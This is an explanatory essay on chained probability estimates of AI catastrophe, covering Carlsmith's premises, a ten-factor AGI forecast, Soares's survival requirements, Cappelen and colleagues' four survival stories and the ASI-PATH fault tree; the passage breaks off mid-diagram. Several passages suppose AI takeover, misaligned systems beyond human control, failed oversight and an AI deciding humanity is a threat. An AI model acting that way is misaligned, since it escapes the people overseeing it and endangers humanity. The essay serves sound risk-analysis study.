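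Kaufman replied that Yudkowsky had misread the estimate, since each probability was already conditional on nothing earlier having gone wrong. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post thought that Kaufman had probably still made the subtler mistake. Kaufman's figures gave only about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did go well, a likely reason is that cryonics had become a large and successful business. In that world people would also put more money into learning how to revive the dead, so most of the later risks would shrink. To account for this, Kaufman would have had to imagine a different world at each of about thirty steps.

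Conditioning on earlier steps can also lower the probability of a later one. Suppose an AI company has three times discovered a dangerous fault in its systems only after the fault caused trouble, and has fixed it each time. The company has shown that it can fix faults, but it failed to foresee all three, which should lower our estimate of the chance that it will prevent a fourth before it does any harm. A modeller who ignores this history will set that probability too high. Failing to condition can therefore push an estimate in either direction, and it makes the product too low only where each step that comes true makes the next one more likely.

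### The pattern in the answers of Carlsmith's reviewers

The steps leading to an AI catastrophe may well be correlated, and a forum analysis of the answers from Carlsmith's reviewers tried to show this. For each pair of his six premises, the analyst calculated whether reviewers who rated one as likely also tended to rate the other as likely. Of the 15 correlations, 13 were positive. For example, reviewers who thought alignment would be hard (premise 3) also tended to think that a trillion dollars of damage would grow into the disempowerment of humanity (premise 5).

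The analyst attributes this to general hunches that influence several answers at once. Someone who expects change to come in sudden jumps will be more pessimistic about both alignment and recovery, because a jump may come before anyone is ready. If a person without this hunch is asked to suppose that alignment has turned out to be hard, they will change their view of alignment but not their view of how likely sudden jumps are, so their estimate for premise 5 will be too low.

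Fifteen coin tosses would give 13 or more heads about 0.4% of the time, but the 15 correlations are not independent as coin tosses are. The analyst admits this, since they all come from the same six columns of numbers. The count of positive correlations also depends heavily on one reviewer, Soares, who had merged several of the premises. The analyst filled in the missing figures by splitting each merged premise evenly, so two premises that together got 95% became about 97.5% each. This gave Soares uniformly high answers. Without him, the answers of the other ten reviewers in the table of Carlsmith's premises yield only ten positive correlations out of 15, and coin tosses would give at least ten heads about 15% of the time. The link between premises 3 and 5 is more robust. Their correlation among those ten reviewers is 0.91 on the analyst's scale (the logarithm of the odds), and it is still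 0.68 without Thorstad, whose answers to both were far below everyone else's.

All 15 correlations could be positive even if every reviewer had conditioned correctly. An optimist might give each of six steps towards a catastrophe a probability of 30%, while a pessimist gives each of them 90%. Their answers would be perfectly correlated, but both may have conditioned correctly, in which case their totals of 0.07% and 53% are what they should believe, given how they see the world. Conversely, if all the reviewers made the same mistake of not conditioning, their answers might show no correlation. Detecting the mistake would require asking the same person about premise 5 twice, once with the earlier premises given and once without, and comparing the answers.

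The correlations do matter to someone who cannot tell which of the two people is right. A reader who gives the optimist and the pessimist even odds should put the first step at 60%, halfway between their estimates. If that step comes true, it is evidence for the pessimist, so the second step rises to 75%. The remaining steps rise to 84%, 88%, 89% and 90%. The product of all six is 27%, which is also the average of the two people's totals. If the reader leaves every step at 60%, the product is less than 5%. Anyone who averages the reviewers' answers premise by premise and then multiplies the averages will therefore make a large error, as will a single forecaster who is torn between two views of AI and takes a middling figure at every step.

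### Probabilities that are never close enough to 1

Avoiding extreme probabilities can push an estimate too low, however the steps are related. Suppose an outcome requires ten steps, and each has a probability of 0.99 given the ones before. The outcome then has a probability of about 90%. The difference between 0.99 and 0.9 seems small on any single step, but a cautious person who writes 0.9 for all ten gets about 35%.

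The more steps there are, the closer to 1 the average probability per step must be to produce the same total. The table gives this average (the geometric mean).

| True probability of the outcome | 3 steps | 6 steps | 10 steps | 24 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| 50% | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| 90% | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.996 |

Someone who never gives a step more than 80% can therefore give any ten-step outcome at most an 11% chance. Yudkowsky thinks that people who have read about overconfidence are especially prone to this. They have learned that things people call 90% likely often happen less than 90% of the time, so they hesitate to write 90%. He adds that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more steps.

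One commenter objected that overconfidence is much more common than underconfidence. Another replied that a long chain of steps produces both. An underconfident forecaster gives each step too low a probability, and multiplying these probabilities gives a total close to zero, which is a very confident estimate.

Forecasters who avoid extreme probabilities can also make the product too high. Suppose an outcome requires three steps, each with a true probability of 10%, and a cautious forecaster gives each of them 30%. The outcome's true probability is 0.1%, but the forecaster's estimate is 2.7%. Such forecasters overestimate small probabilities and underestimate large ones, so their product is too low only when most of the true probabilities are above the middle. This is bound to be the case when someone divides a fairly likely event into many steps. In laboratory experiments, people also often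 overestimate the chance that several likely things will all happen.

This makes the charge hard to prove against Carlsmith. His total of 5% corresponds to an average of about 61% for each of his six premises. A timid person would write down numbers like that, but so would an accurate person if the risk really were 5%. If the true risk were 50%, the average would have to be 89%, and his figures would be much too low. But a critic who says so needs a reason, independent of these figures, to believe the risk is 50%.

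### Stages that an outcome can do without

A chain of required steps covers only one route to the outcome, just as the first blackout model covered only the company's own agent. Suppose you want to get to a wedding. Your car has to start (0.8), and if it does, the road has to be open (0.7), so your chance of arriving by car is 56%. There is also a train, and if you can't get there by car, you have an even chance of catching it in time. That adds half of the remaining 44%, bringing your total chance of arriving to 78%.

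Yudkowsky does not accuse Silver of this mistake, and it is hard to see how Trump could have won the nomination without the delegates or the convention. Kaufman left out alternative routes on purpose, because all the ones people had suggested for cryonics seemed much less likely than the main one. Answering a critic of his own chain, Carlsmith argued that almost any AI takeover would satisfy premises 4 to 6, so if the catastrophe happened despite a false premise, that premise would most likely be 2 or 3. He did not think such cases made up more than about half of the risk.

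If the six premises cover only half of the risk, the total is 10% rather than 5%. Carlsmith's published allowance for the missing cases is only a percentage point or two. He gave the figure of half as a rough upper limit in an online discussion, and he asked the critic to name the missing scenarios and say how likely they were. Still, he conceded more to this criticism than to any other.

### What can be said for long chains

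The chain rule is valid for any number of steps, so all three of Yudkowsky's charges are about the numbers people put into it or the question they use it to answer. Several commenters on his post disliked the word "fallacy" for this reason. One asked whether the fallacy was splitting an event into stages or making particular mistakes while doing so. Another complained that critics can apply the label to any chain with many stages without finding what is wrong with it, and thought this had happened to Kaufman.

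Some outcomes do need many things to go right. For cryonics to work, people have to freeze the body well, keep it frozen without interruption for decades, invent a way to revive it, and take the trouble to use it. Leaving these steps out of an estimate doesn't make them any easier. Kaufman says two friends had mostly convinced him that cryonics was a good bet, and he would have loved it to be one, but he became much more sceptical when he tried to write down what it required. He also asked for more examples of people using the method, and of whether it had helped them, before anyone called it a fallacy.

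There is a little evidence from forecasting that such chains can be accurate. In the discussion of Kaufman's estimate, a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, recalled that the top forecasters there used them all the time and that nobody thought them inaccurate. They might help partly because people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events. For example, a border clash makes war seem near, and asking what would have to happen between the clash and the war usually lowers the estimate. But the evidence is one person's recollection, and it concerns questions that resolve within months and chains of perhaps three or four steps, so it is weak evidence about chains of thirty.

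Carlsmith's main defence of long chains is that the alternative is often also a chain, but with its steps left implicit. He reads Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* as an argument in several steps: superintelligent AI will come eventually, it may come fast, if it comes fast the first such system may gain a decisive advantage, controlling it will be difficult, and an uncontrolled system will seek power. Bostrom put no probabilities on these steps, so readers cannot tell how likely his argument makes the catastrophe. They can easily find each step plausible without asking how likely all of them are to be true together.

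He also expected most people who rejected his 5% estimate to dispute particular premises rather than the use of premises. That was largely true of the reviewers, with Kokotajlo as the main exception.

Evidence that one method is biased doesn't show that another is accurate. Suppose that a chain of required steps gives 5% and a person's overall impression is 30%. Showing that chains tend to come out low is a reason to move up from 5%, but the 30% may also be biased, and nobody has shown in which direction. Listing the many ways a catastrophe could happen can also bias an estimate, since a long list of "not too improbable" routes can push it too high.

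### Ten factors for transformative AGI by 2043

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) is a good test of the three charges because its chain is much longer and bolder than Carlsmith's. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders entered it in an Open Philanthropy essay contest on the future of AI. It estimates the probability that, by 2043, AI will be able to perform nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. This is a forecast of technology rather than catastrophe, but it concerns the same kind of event as Carlsmith's first premise. Its estimate is far lower than the 65% he gives for a weaker kind of system by 2070.

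| What has to happen by 2043 | Probability, given the factors above |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% |
| They find a way for AGIs to learn faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running an AGI costs less than $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% |
| Companies invent cheap, capable robots and build them in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electric power grows enormously | 46% |
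| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself do not derail it | 90% |
| War does not derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
| Severe economic depression does not derail it | 95% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiply the probabilities of a series of required steps and get a 0.4% chance of transformative AGI by 2043. In a passage headed "Is our framework a trick?", they address the objection that this method pushes estimates too low, and discuss Nate Silver's forecast of Donald Trump's chances. They give transformative AGI a 41% chance by 2100.

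They handle conditioning more carefully than the stereotype suggests. They say that each probability takes the earlier factors as given, and that some would be far lower unconditionally, because progress towards AGI would itself speed up chip-making and robotics. But an AGI cannot help build the factories needed to train the first AGI, so they count only the help its less capable predecessors could give. One dependency lowers the probability of a later step. If the algorithms arrive only in 2038, say, only a few years remain to train the systems to do nearly every human job. The difficulty Yudkowsky describes remains, since a reader has to imagine a world in which four hard steps have already succeeded before judging the fifth.

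The criticism that forecasters assign middling probabilities to each step has more force against "Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely". The paper argues that reaching even 10% would require probabilities that feel unreasonably high. With ten factors, they would have to average 79%. Whether that is unreasonable depends on the factors, and Yudkowsky warns against trusting the feeling that it must be. The total is also extremely sensitive to the individual estimates. Halving the chance of failure at every step, so that a 60% chance of success becomes 80% and 90% becomes 95%, raises the product from 0.4% to 12%, a thirtyfold increase. However, several of the paper's estimates are already 90% or more, so it does not avoid high probabilities altogether.

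One can test this charge on the five kinds of derailment without settling anything about AI. Together, their estimates give a 38% chance of avoiding derailment. One can then ask a judge whether, if the technology is otherwise on course for 2043, there is really a 62% chance that some war, law, pandemic, depression or AI-related setback will push it past that date. Someone who answers "perhaps one in three" disagrees with the combined estimate, but might not have noticed this from the five separate figures, each of which looks reasonable. The answer should also depend on when the technology would otherwise arrive, because a war that delays it by five years won't push it past 2043 if it was due ten years earlier.

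Most of the ten stages are required by the definition of the top event. For example, AI would need robots to do nearly all valuable tasks, since many of those tasks are physical. A modeller interested only in computer work could drop the robot stage, and the product would rise to about 0.7%. A better objection is that the factors can make up for one another. Suppose success depends on the sum of five independent quantities, each as likely to fall above its average as below. The chance that all five are above average is 1 in 32, but the chance that their sum is above average is 1 in 2. Similarly, unusually efficient algorithms could make up for a shortage of chips. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that their conditional probabilities already account for this, and that they do allow for AI more efficient than the brain. Readers cannot fully check this reply, because a single figure of 46% for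 chips and power does not show which algorithms they assumed.

### What the record to late 2026 can test

None of the ten factors has a final answer yet, because the deadline is 2043. The record from June 2023 to late 2026 provides much more evidence about some of them than others.

The software factors are the easiest to check. AI systems have become far better at programming, mathematics and long tasks on a computer, which is evidence for the first factor and, for computer work, the second. The remaining tasks may still need an idea that nobody has had. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders defended their 40% for fast learning by contrasting Go with driving. A computer can simulate millions of games of Go and score them by itself, while a driving program has to learn partly on real roads under human supervision. Progress in mathematics, where a computer can often check the answer, is weak evidence about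 jobs that, like driving, have to be learned partly in the real world.

Treating both software factors as certain and leaving the rest unchanged raises the product to only 1.7%. Treating the cost factor as certain too raises it to 10%. The 16% for running costs therefore matters more than any other number in the chain, and people can check it in part. For any job that an AI system already does as well as a paid worker, they can calculate what the system costs per hour of human work it replaces. If the figure is under $25, the system meets the cost condition for that job. That result would also count against the reasoning behind the 16%, which starts from a very high estimate of how much computation the brain performs and requires efficiency to improve by about five orders of magnitude. Critics pointed out in 2023 that AI already matched people at some visual tasks with a tiny fraction of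 the computing power that such an estimate would suggest. But the factor concerns a system that can do nearly everything, and its running cost can't be measured until such a system exists.

Derailments are easy to observe, but their absence has barely changed the estimate so far. No war, pandemic, depression, law or AI-caused setback had stopped progress by late 2026. If the risk is spread evenly over the years to 2043, getting through the first three and a half raises the chance of avoiding derailment for the whole period from 38% to about 45%, and the final estimate from 0.4% to just under 0.5%.

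Anyone can compare the growth in the number of robots, chips and power stations with what the forecast requires, but slow building in 2026 is compatible with a high probability for both the robot factor and the chips and power factor, because these probabilities are conditional. The 60% for robots and the 46% for chips and power apply to a world that already has algorithms for AGI, fast learning and low running costs. In that world, a robot would be worth far more than it is now, and investors would pay for many more factories.

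## Estimating the ways to survive instead of the ways to fail

Carlsmith's chain lists what would have to happen for AI to ruin humanity's future. A model can instead list what would have to happen for humanity to come through safely. Its risk estimate then depends on whether safety requires everything on the list or only one item. Suppose someone gives each of four safeguards a 50% chance of working, regardless of whether the others work. The risk is 94% if humanity needs all four and 6% if any one is enough.

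Writers on AI risk have reversed the question in both of these ways. Nate Soares and Eli Lifland, two of Carlsmith's reviewers, think a good outcome needs many things to go right, so each requirement they add raises the estimated risk. *AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, instead lists separate ways humanity might survive, and the estimate falls with each one added.

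Soares's view is usually called "disjunctive", which can be confusing. If survival needs A, B and C, then catastrophe follows when any one of them fails, so a conjunctive model of survival is a disjunctive model of catastrophe. The EA Forum's entry on the two kinds of model applies the terms to catastrophe, giving a 2022 post by Soares as its disjunctive example and Carlsmith's report as its conjunctive one.

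### When survival needs many things to go right

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares objects that people habitually give middling probabilities. If someone tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of n required steps, their answer will tend towards 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% is close to the geometric mean of these two numbers, and Soares worries that it comes mostly from the number of premises. Carlsmith's hopeful rewording, in which any one of six things is enough for survival, does not reassure him, because someone reasonably uncertain about all six would put the probability of survival near 63 in 64.

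Soares's remedy is to write the case for survival as a chain too. In his example, humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the alignment problem turns out to be fairly easy, and the research culture takes alignment seriously and handles it competently. Someone trying to be suitably uncertain might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which makes the chance of survival 22.5%. Soares doesn't endorse these numbers. He uses them to show that the same caution produces a low risk estimate in one chain and a high one in the other, and that a forecaster has to reconcile the two.

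Carlsmith replied that the example depends mainly on the claim that humanity needs all three conditions. There is surely some chance of survival with less than 20 years to prepare, and a research community of middling competence might solve an easy problem. If survival is certain with all three conditions and has a 30% chance otherwise, the overall chance of survival is 46% rather than 22.5%.

He also thinks that some events are conjunctive. If someone predicts that lightning will strike you next New Year's Day while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery, it makes sense to multiply the probabilities. He thinks a good argument has as many steps as the event involves, and that an underlying factor driving several steps becomes a step of its own. Soares agreed that some arguments are conjunctive and others disjunctive, but thought that the argument for survival was conjunctive.

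Lifland reaches a similar conclusion using an analogy to board games. A good player aims for a position from which victory is likely, rather than just trying not to lose. For AI, that would be a world in which nobody is likely to release a dangerous system. Lifland thinks that Carlsmith's premises lead readers to ask whether some particular system will disempower humanity, when they should ask whether every developer will refrain from releasing such a system. For illustration, if 20 developers each have an independent 5% chance of releasing a disastrous system, the chance that at least one does so is 64%. A reader who pictures a single careful company will give an estimate closer to 5%.

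Carlsmith objected that forecasting a good outcome covers too much, including people's misuse of AI that works as intended and disasters unrelated to AI. This objection concerns the top event, since someone who subtracts the chance of a good future from 100% and calls the rest "AI risk" also counts mediocre futures and nuclear wars. Lifland accepted that the broader scope would make the project harder, but answered that even someone who forecasts only obvious catastrophes has to know which states of the world are stable enough to prevent them.

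In July 2022, Soares published a much longer list of requirements to explain why he put the probability of ruin from advanced AI within our lifetimes at more than 90%. Its roughly sixteen entries fall into three groups. The first covers conditions in the world that make survival possible, such as a leading organisation knowing of a workable plan and having time to carry it out. The second is technical, and requires researchers to solve alignment, much of it without an advanced system to study. The third requires the organisation that reaches advanced AI first to tell real solutions from false ones, notice warning signs and keep its methods from leaking.

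Soares thinks the requirements for survival can partly replace one another and are correlated, so he does not put the chance of survival at 1 in 65,536, as even odds on sixteen independent requirements would. An excellent technical solution might make up for a badly run organisation, and a world competent enough to meet one requirement would probably do better on the rest. He says that however long the list grows, his probability of survival can't fall below the probability that he is wrong about humanity's competence.

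Suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity is competent, in which case each of the sixteen requirements has a 98% chance of success, and a 90% chance that it is not, in which case each has a 50% chance. The probability that all sixteen succeed is then about 7.2%, nearly all of it from the case where humanity is competent. Adding four more requirements would lower it only to 6.7%, so the result depends far more on the judgment about competence than on the number of requirements.

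One forum writer criticizes disjunctive arguments for a "reverse multiple-stage fallacy", in which someone lists many ways for an event to happen, slightly overestimates the probability of each and adds them up. If ten mutually exclusive routes to catastrophe each have a true probability of 1% and a forecaster gives each 4%, the total is 40% instead of 10%. The writer rarely sees anyone do this sum explicitly. More often, people just say that the case for something is disjunctive and leave the overestimates implicit. As with the original multiple-stage fallacy, a critic who makes this charge still has to show that the individual probabilities are wrong.

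A commenter pointed out that Soares's list omits the probability that an AI which goes wrong early would defeat humanity. The list treats this as nearly certain. Someone who puts the chance at only 50% would have to cut the resulting risk roughly in half.

Soares calls the list a toy model and says that his real models are subtler, include more factors and are less clearly articulated. A modeller from health economics complained about this, saying that Carlsmith's was the only published structural model of AI risk and that people who thought it too conjunctive should have published a rival instead of arguing that conjunctive models are biased. The complaint is fair, because Soares gives no probabilities for the individual requirements, or for surviving when one of them fails, so readers cannot tell whether his figure of more than 90% follows from the list.

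Other work comes closer to a model. *Three pillars for avoiding AGI catastrophe*, loosely inspired by a conversation with Soares, reduces the requirements to technical alignment research, safety-conscious deployment decisions, and coordination between the organisations that might deploy AI. In its view, humanity needs "some sufficient combination of success" on all three, so strength in one can offset weakness in another. *A model based approach to AI existential risk* reports a discussion of an explicit model. The participants thought that Carlsmith's chain leaned towards optimism because it makes survival disjunctive. They recommended balancing it with a pessimistic chain of requirements for survival, rather than replacing it with one.

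### The four survival stories

A survival story is a type of future in which AI does not destroy humanity. Cappelen and colleagues start from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. In each of their four survival stories, one of these premises is false.

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
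- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make AI extremely powerful.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: extremely powerful AI with dangerous goals exists, but people can reliably detect and disable it.

Destruction here includes extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a world in which people can no longer make meaningful choices about their lives. It does not include a world that AI governs while leaving people a good deal of freedom in private life. The time frame is a few thousand years.

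Such a long horizon makes every survival story harder to believe. A technical plateau has to last through thousands of years of research. Preventing superintelligence may also not be enough, because millions of human-level systems in charge of the economy and weapons might be dangerous too. A ban has to last as long as people are tempted to break it, and none of the precedents, such as the end of airships after the Hindenburg disaster, has lasted close to a thousand years.

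Alignment is easier in one respect, because the AI only has to lack any reason to destroy people, even if it isn't good. But an indifferent AI might still compete with people for resources. If it peacefully left Earth instead, companies would go back to working on systems they could use.

The long horizon may hurt oversight most. Every method of control depends on something fallible, such as a human supervisor or an off switch, and small risks add up over time. If oversight had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing fatally in any year, independently of other years, its chance of lasting 2,000 years would be about 14%.

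To turn the stories into a risk, Cappelen and colleagues imagine a series of biased coins. If the first lands heads, humanity survives. If it lands tails, humanity has to toss the second, and so on, and four tails mean destruction. This is the chain rule applied to failures:

P(destruction) = P(no technical plateau) × P(no cultural plateau given no technical plateau) × P(alignment fails given no plateau) × P(oversight fails given no plateau and no alignment)

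The paper uses five imaginary forecasters as examples. Each entry in the table is the chance that a story succeeds if the earlier stories have failed.

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
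| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

A sixth forecaster, the "hesitant pessimist", gives every story somewhere between 5% and 25%, which puts the risk between 32% and 81%. (The paper has 24% for the lower figure, which is what five stories would give.)

One conclusion Cappelen and colleagues draw is that reasonable disagreements about the stories compound into enormous disagreements about the risk. The pessimist puts the probability of destruction at about 66% and the strong optimist puts it at 0.01%, a factor of 6,561. The paper mistakenly applies this factor to survival, saying that the strong optimist thinks it 6,561 times as likely as the pessimist does. The probabilities of survival are 99.99% for the strong optimist and 34% for the pessimist, a factor of about three.

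The other conclusion is that the risk is significant, say 5% or more. Somebody who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance must give alignment and oversight together more than a 75% chance to keep the risk below 5%. The paper treats these as strong commitments, but they look weaker when divided among the four stories. A chance of about 55% for each plateau and 50% each for alignment and oversight gives the same 5%. These odds hardly seem extreme, and the paper calls a person who holds them a moderate optimist.

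The moderate optimist's 6.25% is also what Soares's rule gives for four steps, 1 in 2⁴. Although the paper is about survival, its formula multiplies the probabilities of the conditions for catastrophe, as Carlsmith's does, so the number of conditions affects the result in the same way. This table shows the risk when every story is equally likely to fail.

| Chance that each story fails | 3 stories | 4 stories | 5 stories | 6 stories |
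|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 6% | 3% | 1.6% |
| 0.8 | 51% | 41% | 33% | 26% |
| 0.9 | 73% | 66% | 59% | 53% |

With four stories, raising each answer from 0.5 to 0.8 makes the estimated risk more than six times as high. Going from four stories to six cuts the estimate by three quarters for someone who answers 0.5 each time, but only by about a fifth for someone who answers 0.9. Some of the extra stories might be new, while others might come from splitting an old one, such as by dividing alignment into AI that cares about people and AI that is indifferent to them. If a judge who answered 0.5 for the original story answers 0.5 again for both parts, the estimated risk halves even though the judge has learned nothing new.

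### Stories that depend on one another

Cappelen and colleagues call their calculation a Swiss cheese model, which pictures safety barriers as slices of cheese. An accident happens only if a hazard passes through a hole in every slice. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, points out that such barriers normally work at the same time. During the Covid pandemic, governments closed borders, households limited their shopping trips and individuals washed their hands, and each measure helped whether or not the others were in place. A survival story, by contrast, matters only when the earlier ones have failed, and whatever made them fail may also weaken it.

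Grossi expects that the best way to supervise powerful AI will be to use AI, which works only if the supervising AI is aligned. Someone with no information might give oversight a 50% chance of working, split evenly between methods that use AI and methods that do not. Once alignment has failed, the methods that use AI fail too, so oversight has only a 25% chance and the overall risk rises from 6.25% to 9.4%. Grossi then adds a third method of oversight, banning the research altogether, which has also failed by this stage. With the original 50% split three ways, only a third of it remains, and the risk becomes 10.4%.

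The direction of the change is plausible, but its size depends on how one sorts the methods. Someone who distinguishes four methods that do not need aligned AI and one that does would cut the 50% by only a fifth and put the risk at 7.5%. Grossi relies on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities one has no reason to rank, and admits that it is controversial. Cappelen and colleagues could also answer that their 50% for oversight already assumed that alignment had failed. Grossi's example still shows how much a person has to imagine before giving that number.

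The same paper objects that models of this type are linear. In the model, disaster passes through the layers in a fixed order, but accidents in complex systems often come from unexpected interactions between the parts. Grossi's main example is a failed ban, in which an accident frightens the world into cutting off money for AI research. A powerful system emerges anyway, mostly by improving itself, and people have only outdated methods to control it. The system may also learn from the historical record that humanity tried to prevent its existence, and conclude that humanity is a threat.

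The chain rule can accommodate this in principle, because the probabilities for alignment and oversight already assume that there is no successful ban. But that assumption covers both worlds in which nobody tried to get a ban and worlds in which people tried and failed, and oversight may be much harder after a failed attempt. Suppose that without any attempt at a ban, alignment and oversight each have a 50% chance of failing, so the risk is 25%. An attempt has a 30% chance of success, but if it fails, oversight's chance of failing rises to 75%. The risk with the attempt is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.75, or about 26%. The attempt therefore raises the risk slightly, and a modeller who keeps the probabilities for the other layers fixed would miss this.

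Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, doubts that a technical plateau would end the danger. AI well short of superintelligence could spread through the economy, government and the armed forces and gradually weaken them, until a shock makes them collapse together. Financial crises can develop this way, without any single powerful bank causing them. The system withstands shocks until the banks' reserves have fallen too low.

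In their replies to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say that such a future would not count as a technical plateau, because the AI was powerful enough to cause extinction over a long period. This keeps the model consistent, but it also makes a technical plateau harder to reach than the name suggests. Anyone who gave it a 50% chance while picturing only a world without superintelligence should lower that estimate.

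Vredenburgh would also widen the top event to include a future in which people survive with very low wellbeing. Cappelen and colleagues accept that their definition excludes this future, but they find it hard to see how it would come about, since an AI that competed with people for resources seems more likely to drive them to extinction than to keep them at subsistence. If they are wrong, the wider definition would raise the risk in every row of their table.

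### Survival stories missing from the list

The philosopher Leonard Dung thinks the method can overestimate the risk even if every number in it is right. The formula gives the probability that all the listed stories fail, which equals the probability of destruction only if humanity has no other way to survive. If there is another way, the formula counts some futures in which people survive as destruction.

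Dung's example is a "multipolar" world with many superhuman AI systems that keep growing more powerful, so neither plateau has occurred. Many of them have goals that conflict with human ones, so alignment has failed, and some are completely beyond human control. Humanity survives because any system that tried to take over would face opposition from the others. Dung compares this with how humanity has so far survived its own members, because no individual is capable of destroying it and a large group with that aim would find it hard to organise.

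Cappelen and colleagues classed multipolar worlds as a limiting case of oversight. Dung finds this a stretch, since they define oversight as people detecting and disabling dangerous systems, but does not think the classification matters much. It matters more whether whoever estimated the probability of oversight had multipolar worlds in mind. If not, the estimate was too low, even if the definition technically covers those worlds.

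Dung rejects a catch-all story for the same reason. A modeller can always complete the list by adding a fifth story that covers every kind of survival the other four leave out, but nobody can judge how likely a category is without some idea of what it contains. In Grossi's example, someone who gives the catch-all an even chance halves the moderate optimist's risk from 6.25% to 3.1%. If the catch-all contains four separate stories, each with an even chance, the risk drops to 0.4%. Nobody knows how the unknown stories would affect the known ones, either.

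Grossi concludes that there is no sensible basis for putting a number or range on the catch-all, and so probably none for putting one on the risk itself. This goes slightly too far, because the catch-all can only reduce the risk. Leaving it out therefore gives an upper bound on the risk, given the other four estimates.

Cappelen and colleagues agree "in principle" that their model gives an upper bound on risk, and they are happy to add multipolar worlds as a fifth survival story. If that story had a 20% chance of coming true when the other four had failed, the pessimist's risk would fall from 66% to 52% and the moderate optimist's from 6.25% to 5%.

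They are unsure how much the fifth story adds. In a simple model they describe, a world with one dominant AI is safe only if that AI is aligned. In a world with many AIs, the probability that an AI is aligned becomes the proportion of systems that are aligned, and if the systems bargain, the aligned ones secure a matching share of resources for humanity. But the systems might fight instead of bargaining, the misaligned ones might find it easy to destroy humanity, and the aligned ones might be weaker.

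Cappelen and colleagues also doubt that the stories they left out make much difference in practice. Suppose you estimate the chance that a friend will come to your party by listing reasons to stay away, such as illness, a better party or trouble with a babysitter. You will have missed a few, but if your friend doesn't come, the reason will most likely be on your list. They think their stories likewise cover most of the main ways humanity might plausibly survive.

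This defence works better for high estimates of the risk than for low ones. Suppose that unlisted stories account for 5% of humanity's total chance of survival. The pessimist's four stories give a 34.4% chance of survival, so the total is 36.2%, and the risk falls only from 66% to 64%. The moderate optimist's four stories give 93.75%, so the total is 98.7%, and the risk falls from 6.25% to 1.3%. So even a nearly complete list can overstate a small risk several times over. People also know from experience why guests miss parties, but they have no experience of civilisations surviving alongside superhuman AI.

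### Whether the two methods give true bounds

The usual method has the opposite weakness, according to Dung. An argument like Carlsmith's describes one kind of catastrophe, and others, such as deliberate misuse of AI, may add to the risk. One can add up the probabilities of several such "destruction stories", counting each only where the earlier ones do not occur, but the total will be too low if the list is incomplete. Dung therefore recommends using destruction stories for a lower bound and survival stories for an upper bound.

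Vredenburgh observes that people debating AI risk usually assume humanity will survive and ask what might end it, while people using the survival-story method assume it will be destroyed and ask what might prevent that. Vredenburgh thinks the survival-story method helps people divide up the possibilities and reach better-justified probabilities. Cappelen and colleagues like it because sceptics then have to explain how humanity will survive, instead of only criticising stories of doom. Dung thinks neither side is entitled to treat its own view as the default. Because the models have different defaults, futures that nobody has described count as survival in Carlsmith's chain and as destruction in the survival-story model.

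If every destruction story guarantees the top event and every survival story rules it out, then for any coherent judge

P(at least one listed destruction story) ≤ P(top event) ≤ P(no listed survival story)

For example, someone who gives the destruction stories a combined probability of 10%, and sees a 40% chance that all the survival stories fail, should put the risk between 10% and 40%.

But these limits apply to what the judge should believe given their other answers, which may be wrong. Suppose that each of the four survival stories has only a 10% chance if the earlier ones fail, and that the list leaves out a fifth story with a 20% chance. The true risk is 52%. A forecaster who gives each of the four an even chance calculates an "upper bound" of 6%. Leaving out the fifth story raised the figure by a quarter, but the misjudged probabilities cut it to about a tenth of what it should have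 been. When Cappelen and colleagues use the party example to defend their method, they include the condition that you have "correctly estimated each individual risk".

A lower bound can be wrong in the same way. Carlsmith's 5% may be above the true risk if he was too pessimistic about his premises, even if he left out many routes to catastrophe. The superforecasters' median answers to the same six questions multiply to only 0.2%.

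Both bounds must also concern the same top event. Carlsmith's deadline is 2070, while the survival stories cover a few thousand years. The different periods don't make the bounds inconsistent, because a catastrophe before 2070 also falls within the longer period, but they may leave a very wide gap between the bounds. The different definitions are a bigger problem. Carlsmith counts futures in which people permanently lose any say over what happens. Some of these futures might leave people free in their private lives, and Cappelen and colleagues would not call those destruction. Dung would take a lower bound above the upper bound as proof that at least one of the estimates is flawed, but differing definitions could produce the same result even if both estimates were correct.

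## Fault trees and the pathways they leave out

A premise chain such as Carlsmith's follows a single route to catastrophe, while a fault tree can join many routes with OR gates. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) presents such a tree, called ASI-PATH, for artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that is significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. The tree's structure comes from the published literature, and it contains no probabilities.

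### The ASI-PATH tree

The top event is a major global catastrophe, such as human extinction, caused by an ASI with a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough power to dominate the world completely. The ASI must also arise from a "takeoff", a succession of ever more intelligent AIs that begins when people build a "seed AI" that can improve its own hardware or software.

```
              An ASI causes a major global catastrophe
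                                |
                               AND
               _________________|_________________
              |                                   |
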